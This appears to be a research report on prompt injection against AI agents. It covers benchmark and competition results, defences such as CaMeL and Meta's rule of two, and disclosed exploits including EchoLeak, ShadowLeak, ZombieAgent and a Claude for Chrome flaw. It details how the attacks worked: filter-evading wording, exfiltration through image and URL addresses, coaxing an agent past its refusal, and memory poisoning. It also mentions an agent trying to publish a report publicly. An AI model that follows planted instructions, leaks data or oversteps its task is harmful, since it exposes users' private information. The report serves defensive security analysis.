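Most defences appear effective against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and overcame most of them. Similarly, The Hacker News (2025) reported that baseline defences for Google's Gemini models were ineffective against automated attacks that adapted to them. Google DeepMind concluded that protection would need several layers, from the model down to the hardware.

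To attack a detector adaptively, an attacker can write a candidate text, test it on a copy of the detector and the model, keep the versions that get furthest, and change them again. The detector makes the attack harder because the final text must get past it and still be followed by the model. But a program can try thousands of versions, and anyone can download some of the published detectors.

A company could reasonably defend imperfect filters by arguing that its attackers know much less than these researchers did. That argument applies best to attackers who send the same crude email to everybody. Secrecy helps less against an attacker who can open an account with the same product and practise on it.

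### What happens when hundreds of people try

Public competitions pay outsiders to look for attacks, so they produce far more varied attacks than one research team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a July 2025 paper on one such competition, reports attack success rates near 100% across many models and settings.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a later competition on indirect injection, hosted by the security firm Gray Swan. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the attacker had to cause a harmful action without the user noticing. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

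The 3.2% is a share of all attempts, including those of participants still learning what works, so it does not mean that models improved from nearly 0% resistance to 97% in a few months. If each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among the models, Opus 4.5 would have faced about 21,000, and even at a 0.5% success rate, about 100 would have succeeded.

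CAISI helped with the analysis and summarised it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so a company cannot choose a safe model by its general benchmark scores. Some families of attack worked across many scenarios and models, probably because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often also worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was much less common. An attacker with enough time could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and then use it on companies with less resistant ones.

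The competition also produced 95 attacks that worked against the open model Qwen but not against any of the closed models. Gray Swan published those 95 and shared the more dangerous attacks only with developers and government institutes.

People may no longer be the strongest attackers. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier injection arena, using scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Few outsiders could build such an attacker today, but a competition with only human attackers may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

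### The rates developers publish

Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic often gives results with and without the safeguards that surround the model in its products:

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Share of attacks that succeed, with 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% | 1.4% |
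| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | At least one success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | Success on a single attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on their system cards, and those for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's announcement of its browser extension. In that announcement, the original safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. The rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 was 13.8% without safeguards, 10.8% with the original set and 1.9% with the improved set, so the improved set narrowed the gap between the two models from 5.8 percentage points to 0.5.

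The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra production safeguards. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

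The smaller Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers nearly as well as Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resisted, averaged over individual attempts. This share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% for indirect attacks by GPT-Red, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), so a company that chooses it may not get the flagship's level of protection.

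Both developers released newer flagships in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of these figures describes them.

These numbers don't support a ranking of the models, because some are rates per attempt and others are rates within 200 attempts. They also cover different tasks, and a model's rate for writing code is a poor guide to its rate in a browser. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives 7.03% for code but 31% for a browser before safeguards. The attackers also differ. OpenAI used its own automated attacker, while Anthropic used an in-house attacker for some tests and Gray Swan's for others. Gray Swan's benchmark allowed 15 attempts, so the 20% that Schneier on Security reported there for the strongest GPT-5.6 model is not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% in OpenAI's test.

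Comparisons with a developer's own earlier models have a similar limit. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. That may well have been true, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the later competition.

None of the figures measures the chance that a particular company will suffer a breach, a point TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how many attacks the company faces and what the agent has permission to do.

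### Better resistance and determined attackers

The improvement looks real, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models do much better than their predecessors in the same series of tests. Gray Swan, an outside firm, also measured lower attack success rates for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. The weakest part of the evidence is OpenAI's use of GPT-Red for both training and testing, because a model can learn the habits of one attacker. OpenAI's jailbreak tests included attackers that it had kept out of training, and GPT-6 Astra still did better than earlier models. This result partly addresses the concern, but the support is indirect because jailbreaks are a different problem from indirect injection.

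Some attacks could still succeed against Opus 5 despite its score of zero in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and attacks had a true success rate of p in each, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁹. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 2.3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but the increase from 11% to 81% that CAISI found came from attacks unlike those tested before.

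Models may also behave differently in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody has shown that this suspicion distorts prompt injection scores.

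Better resistance mostly means more work for an attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 27 tries for one success at a 3.77% success rate, and 476 at 0.21%. The extra work is enough to stop many people who write their attacks by hand, and a company has a fair chance of noticing 476 strange emails to one mailbox. Better resistance offers less protection against an attacker who spreads the emails over many companies or learns from each failure.

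The better tests now keep changing so that they stay difficult as models improve. Gray Swan's injection arena ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes, in which participants attack agents in the form that customers use.

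## Experiments on controls placed around the model

Because training cannot rule out prompt injection, a provider can also use ordinary code to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds, much as per-user permissions limit what a search can return. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

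### How CaMeL handles a request

Researchers have repeatedly tested one such design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this proposal. When the agent has to send a document to an address given in an email, the quarantined model finds the address. An attacker can make it return a different address, and the agent will send the document there.

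Suppose the clerk asks the agent to send a supplier the invoice requested in its latest email, at the address given there. CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. The program fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an invoice number and an address in a fixed format. The privileged model sees neither.
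3. An interpreter, the ordinary code that runs the program, records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's rules.

If s(x) is the set of sources behind a value x, then anything the program computes from several values inherits all their sources:

$$s\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=s(x_1)\cup\dots\cup s(x_n)$$

The address came from the supplier's email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The company's rule might let the agent send the invoice if the address is already on file, and otherwise require it to ask the clerk. Values also carry tags showing who may read them, so another rule could stop payroll data from going to a supplier. If the email contains an instruction to delete next week's meetings, it has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting meetings.

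### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Some later tests found much lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). Two less rigid designs, SecureClaw and Progent, completed 59 each. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured about 30% for CaMeL, using the small model GPT-4o-mini.

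The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, because the privileged model has to write a working program before it sees any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

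In a separate test based on AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks never worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test does not measure how much CaMeL would help a strong model against a better attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's rules about data off and relied on the separation between its two models. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with those rules on and off. They also tested their own agent, Randori, and proved that the software it runs on enforces its information-flow rules.

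| System | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 71% |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 75% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 432 | 65% |

The experiment used only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates are uncertain by 19 to 27 percentage points either way. Attack rates were low with the rules off because, in about two-thirds of the cases, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's request would never include, so planning first was enough to defeat it.

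The rules block many legitimate tasks because those tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, for example by paying a bill according to a file. Randori avoids this problem by letting the privileged model approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance. Without that option, its completion rate fell by 10 to 12 points on the two models that Garby and colleagues tested this way.

### False facts and other gaps

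Both successful attacks on Randori used that exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation worked the same way. An interpreter can record that payment details came from a file, but it cannot verify that they are correct.

False information is a greater problem when the agent only answers a question. If the quarantined model summarises a poisoned page, the program returns the wrong procedure to the clerk, and no rule about sending email applies.

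CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents call other agents. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent summarised a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction, then asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted data, but the second agent received it as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data separately between agents stopped every attack in their benchmark, but lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

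Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL's own code. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, and the code that handles these retries does not track secrets. If whether the program fails depends on a secret, an attacker who can keep causing retries could learn the secret one bit at a time.

### Six patterns and what each takes away

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The table applies them to the company's applications.

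| Pattern | How it works | Use at the company | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Opening a named invoice | Summaries, and any request that is not on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Emailing today's schedule to a manager | Extra steps when the agent learns something new |
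| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding which emails contain invoices | Answers that combine details from several emails |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Saving a summary of a supplier's email | A choice of next step based on what the email says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Sending the requested invoice, as above | Open-ended requests, such as "deal with today's supplier emails" |
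| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's question before the model writes the answer | Quoting a price on the public website | A reply that responds to the customer's own wording |

Context minimisation protects against the user, and the others protect mainly against documents and emails. None of them guarantees that the content is accurate. In the schedule example, a planted calendar entry can change what the manager reads in the email, although it cannot change who receives it.

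Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning first, because untrusted text should rarely determine its steps. That seems right for sending a schedule, but it is less convincing for the company's agent, whose main job is to respond to suppliers' requests.

### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, or it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than the equivalent in Willison's three conditions for data theft, so it also covers an agent that deletes the week's meetings.

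The company's agent has all three properties, and as with Willison's conditions, removing any one would make it less useful. Depending on which was removed, the clerk would lose help with new suppliers, checks of invoices against orders, or automatic replies.

Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. The company's agent could research a new supplier online without access to company data, then turn off all outside communication before opening the finance folder. The clerk could not go back to the web in that session. A planted web page could still distort the agent's report on the supplier, and Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation.

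### When one confidential file restricts everything after it

Information-flow tracking tends to become stricter as a task goes on. Once the agent has read the payroll, the system has to assume that anything it writes afterwards may contain payroll data. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measure it as:

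$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\text{tool calls that introduce or follow sensitive data}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

If an agent makes ten tool calls, 𝓛 is 8/10 when it opens the payroll on the third call and 2/10 when it can wait until the ninth. The rules are more likely to stop a marked call than an unmarked one, but they won't necessarily do so.

Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls divided among several agents, without running a language model. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised 𝓛 by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed them. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents reduced 𝓛, as did using more agents. However, adding agents made monitoring harder, because the number of links in a fully connected group rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

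Even the best arrangement did not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For instance, code could check a payroll file and pass on only whether a payment matches it. The company would then need to consider what someone could learn by requesting many checks.

### Tool permissions on harder tasks

Progent controls which tools an agent may call and updates those permissions during the task. If the clerk asks for a summary of the inbox, for example, the agent could read mail but not send it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that Progent lowered AgentDojo completion rates by at most 7 points. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

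Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Another system, ROPE, accepts a sensitive value such as a payee only if it can trace the value back to the user. ROPE lowered task completion by no more than 7 points, which suggests that tracking where values come from need not be as restrictive as it is in CaMeL. However, several of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

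The costs rise sharply when an agent has to change its plan. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks do, and they also involve more tools and about twice as many steps. These are the completion rates without an attack, including those for DRIFT, which plans first but can revise the plan:

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
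|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 33% | 13% | 0% |

Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL's score of zero is almost a direct result of the test's design, because every task needs a step that the agent cannot know about in advance. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation. The results therefore describe unattended, open-ended work, and their relevance to a company depends on how much of its own work is like that.

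*INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on agents that run computer commands. The Progent version made the agents 64% to 75% less useful on three of four models. The simplified version of CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate, but it left out most of CaMeL's structure. The result mainly suggests that companies that copy only one part of a design may not get its full protection.

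### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an agent that writes and runs software. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new ability, and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Some products leave sandboxes off by default. The security company Sophos gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent whose documentation calls its sandbox an imperfect boundary.

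A sandbox does not protect the data inside it, as the custom GPTs showed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a sandboxed agent that analyses a company's database and can still reveal confidential figures in its charts.

Limits on outgoing connections guard against that kind of leak. The company could let its agent email only addresses on file, though the clerk would then have to handle first contact with a new supplier. It could also, as Meta suggests, let the agent open only URLs that came from trusted sources, not URLs it composed itself. Data could still escape through a permitted reply, for example in invisible characters.

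These limits can also stop ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No attacker was involved, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

### Time and money

The stricter designs are slower because they call models more often. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task for CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. The paper describes this as one to two orders of magnitude slower than no defence, but its other figures imply a factor of roughly 8 to 15.

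In AgentSys's tests, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, Progent 2.60 million and DRIFT 2.37 million. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a screen cost $5.40 to run on 17 tasks, or about 32 cents each, with up to five attempts per task. Adding a consistency check on web pages raised the total to $11.57. These sums are small compared with the loss from a diverted payment, but they add up if an agent handles thousands of routine emails a day.

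### How carefully people approve

Many of these designs ask a person when the rules give no clear answer. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use an AI agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943, six more than the check alone.

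The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk with access to real accounts. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check its default. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when a company asks for it too often.

The automated check is itself a language model, so it can make mistakes. To make it harder to deceive, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the documents the agent has read. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

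People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than safety concerns. How the agent presents a request also affects how well people can review it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email is much easier to review on a desktop than through a voice assistant, and that even a careful reader will miss hidden characters.

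The phone call that the finance manual requires for a change of bank details remains useful because it checks the change against information that the attacker's email cannot alter. An "approve" button under the agent's own summary does not provide this check.

### Strictness that varies with the stakes

The main objection to strict controls is that companies buy agents for work they cannot fully specify in advance. If the clerk asks the agent to deal with the day's supplier emails, one supplier may want a copy of an invoice and another a phone call. An agent that must plan before reading the emails cannot handle these requests, so it has no advantage over ordinary software. AgentDyn's results support this objection.

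One reply is to apply the strictest controls only where a mistake would be serious. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers. The agent could read internal information after a basic check of its source. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files based on untrusted data, and full checks and stronger approval to send email or money. They did not test the proposal, but Claude Code already works similarly. It edits files within a project without a separate check, because the user can review and undo the changes, and sends riskier actions to the automated check.

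Low-risk actions can combine into a serious one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed only to search for and move files, but could still move confidential documents to a public drive. A tiered system therefore still has to track where data came from and where it is going.

Varying the strictness also cannot make every task both possible and secure. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system whose developers found that many benchmark tasks require data to move in ways that no secure rule would allow. If the clerk wants the agent to pay emailed invoices as written, the company must either accept the risk of a false invoice or have someone check each one. It could still let the agent read and draft freely and send routine replies to addresses on file, while the finance department handles payments and changes of bank details.

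## Vulnerabilities that researchers found in live products

Security researchers also attack live products, usually through their own accounts, and normally report a flaw to the vendor before publishing it. An attacker has to get text into the application, wait for something to trigger it, reach private data and send that data out. To fix the flaw, the vendor has to block at least one of these steps.

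### EchoLeak: one email to an employee

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards.

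Microsoft had a filter to catch prompt injections. The researchers worded their email as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the filter let it through.

The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question whose search returned it. An outsider can't know that question in advance, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many routine staff matters, each of which could match different questions in a vector search. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot searches, but in the researchers' tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

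The planted text told the model to pick out the most sensitive item in its input. That input could include the conversation so far and any files, emails or chat messages that Copilot had retrieved.

Copilot could not send email, so the researchers had it put the stolen text into the web address of an image, which a browser requests without waiting for a click. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but its code missed an alternative way of writing them. The browser would also load images only from approved domains, but one of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and this service passed the data on. The planted text also told Copilot not to cite the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

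*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the repair to May 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In June it published an advisory under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

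Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning the employee only had to use Copilot normally. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email but required the user to click a link. Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as an extended version of thefts researchers had already demonstrated in about a dozen products.

### A calendar invitation read by Gemini

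In January 2026, the company Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in how Google's assistant Gemini handled calendars. The attacker sent the target a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the target asked Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation, summarised the target's private meetings for a particular day and created a new event with the summary in its description. It gave the target a harmless answer. The Hacker News quotes Miggo's finding that many companies' calendar settings would have let the attacker see the new event.

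Limits on links, images and web requests would not have stopped the attack, because the data did not leave through any of them. Filters also had little to detect, because each instruction resembled something a user might reasonably ask. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo concluded that defences based on simple patterns are inadequate. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, but neither news account describes the fix.

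### Reprompt: a link that asks the question

A link to the consumer version of Copilot could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. In *Reprompt*, researchers at the security company Varonis describe how they used this feature to steal a user's data after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Training a model to prioritize users' instructions over outside text does little to stop this attack, because the application presents the attacker's text as the user's own.

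In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the user's name, location and last topic of conversation in web addresses that it opened. A safeguard removed sensitive text from the address, but only on the first request, so the data got out when Copilot repeated the request. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions based on what it had received, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed everything the attacker took. The theft also continued after the user closed the tab.

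Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis said at the time that the attack did not affect enterprise customers. In June, however, Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that the same kind of link worked on the enterprise product's search page, where it could reach a company's emails, meetings and files.

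Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak sent data out in the address of an image. Microsoft's code disabled such images only after Copilot had finished writing its answer, and by then the browser had requested them. The approved domains included Bing, whose image search fetched outside addresses much as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, but EchoLeak had exposed a similar gap in the same product a year earlier.

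### ShadowLeak, its repair and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent can search the web and can read a user's inbox if the user connects Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that began with an email containing instructions in text too small or too pale for a person to notice. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails, it read the planted email, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened a URL that contained both.

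At first, the agent refused plain requests to send personal details and treated the attacker's address as suspicious. The researchers then presented the request as a compliance task, told the agent to keep trying, and had it encode the details so that they were no longer readable as a name and address. A simple version of the attack worked about half the time, according to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory that accompanied the research. The final version worked every time in repeated tests.

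The web request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's employer could not have seen it in its own network traffic. The researchers also found no limit on which sites the agent could contact. They reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

After the repair, ChatGPT could open a web address exactly as it appeared in an email but could not change it or add anything to it. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware's researchers got around this rule. They supplied a set of ready-made addresses, each standing for a letter, a digit or a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in sequence, without altering any of them.

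The same calculation applies to any agent that can choose among addresses an attacker controls. If there are N addresses and the agent opens n of them, the attacker can learn up to:

$$n\log_2 N\ \text{bits}$$

With 37 addresses, one for each of the 26 letters, the ten digits and a space, each address the agent opens can reveal up to 5.2 bits. In principle, a salary that takes 16 yes-or-no answers to extract would take four addresses. Preventing the agent from writing its own addresses therefore slows a leak but doesn't stop it. To stop it, a vendor has to keep the agent away from sites the attacker can observe, or prevent private data from influencing which addresses it opens.

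ZombieAgent could also use ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes about the user between conversations. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but the researchers found that it could still use memory first and the service afterwards. If a user shared a poisoned file, ChatGPT would store an instruction to read the attacker's email before answering each message, and would follow that instruction in every later conversation. In another attack, which sent no data out, the researchers altered a stored medical history and caused ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

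Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* compares such fixes to designing a highway barrier for small cars after a small car crashes.

### What would have stopped each attack

The controls in the last column follow from how each attack worked. Nobody has tested them against the original products.

| Attack | Entry and trigger | Data reached | Way out | Control that would have stopped it |
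|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email, then a question whose search returned it | Anything in Copilot's input | An image address, through a Teams service | Not loading images from addresses the model wrote |
| Gemini calendar flaw | An invitation, then a question about the schedule | Private meetings | A new calendar event | Choosing the tools before reading the invitation |
| Reprompt | One click on a link | Personal details and past conversations | Web addresses that Copilot opened | Waiting for the user to submit the question |
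| ShadowLeak | An email, then a request to research the inbox | Emails and other connected data | A web address the agent completed | Turning off web access once the agent has read email |
| ZombieAgent | An email or shared file, then ordinary use | Emails, conversations and stored memories | A choice among ready-made addresses | The same, applied to stored memories as well |

Some of these controls barely inconvenience users, such as requiring someone who follows a link to Copilot to press a key to submit the question. Turning off web access takes away more, because users connected Gmail to Deep Research to combine their inbox with web research. Choosing the tools in advance would stop Gemini from creating an event when the user only asked about Tuesday's schedule but, as usual with this control, would also rule out open-ended requests.

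Reddy and Gujral propose several further measures for Copilot, including tracking where text came from and keeping outside emails separate from internal documents. Full separation would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent employees from asking Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the contract.

Filters and the model's training failed, and so did deterministic controls written in ordinary code. This code removed Copilot's links, checked its approved domains and stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. It enforced its rules consistently, but the rules did not cover everything the products could do. In Gemini, too, safeguards against leaks through images did not cover the browsing tool, according to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*. A vendor that relies on such controls therefore has to review them whenever it adds a feature.

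### Browser agents and stored memory in 2026

A browser agent can act on any website where its user is logged in. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four disclosures of attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One, from the company Manifold Security, concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, including reading Gmail and changing sales records, that start with a click on Anthropic's website. Its code did not check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension with permission to run code on that website could forge one. By default, the user must still approve the task, but users can turn approval off. TechRadar reports a severity of 7.7 out of 10 with approval on and 9.6 with it off.

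The attack uses a forged click and doesn't require anyone to mislead the model. Browsers already mark whether a click is genuine, so failing to check was a conventional programming error that ordinary code could have fixed completely. The error was more serious because a forged click could start a task that the model would carry out across several private accounts.

This flaw also followed an incomplete repair. In May, researchers had disclosed ClaudeBleed, which let any other extension take over the agent, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*. Anthropic responded by restricting other extensions to the fixed tasks, The Hacker News (2026) reports, so they could no longer send their own instructions but could still start the tasks. Manifold reported this on 21 May and found that the flaw remained when it tested again on 7 July.

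The company LayerX attacked six AI browsers with a web page that presented its instructions as part of a game. The browsers then copied the user's passwords and sent them to the attacker. The attack, called BioShocking, combined prompt injection with poisoned memory. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's fix reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller vendors did not reply.

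Poisoned memory is harder to investigate than a poisoned email because the damage can appear long after the attack, in an unrelated conversation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for hostile text to enter an agent's memory and nine structural weaknesses that let attackers use them. A vendor that repairs the original entry point also has to find and delete any hostile instructions that users' agents have already stored.

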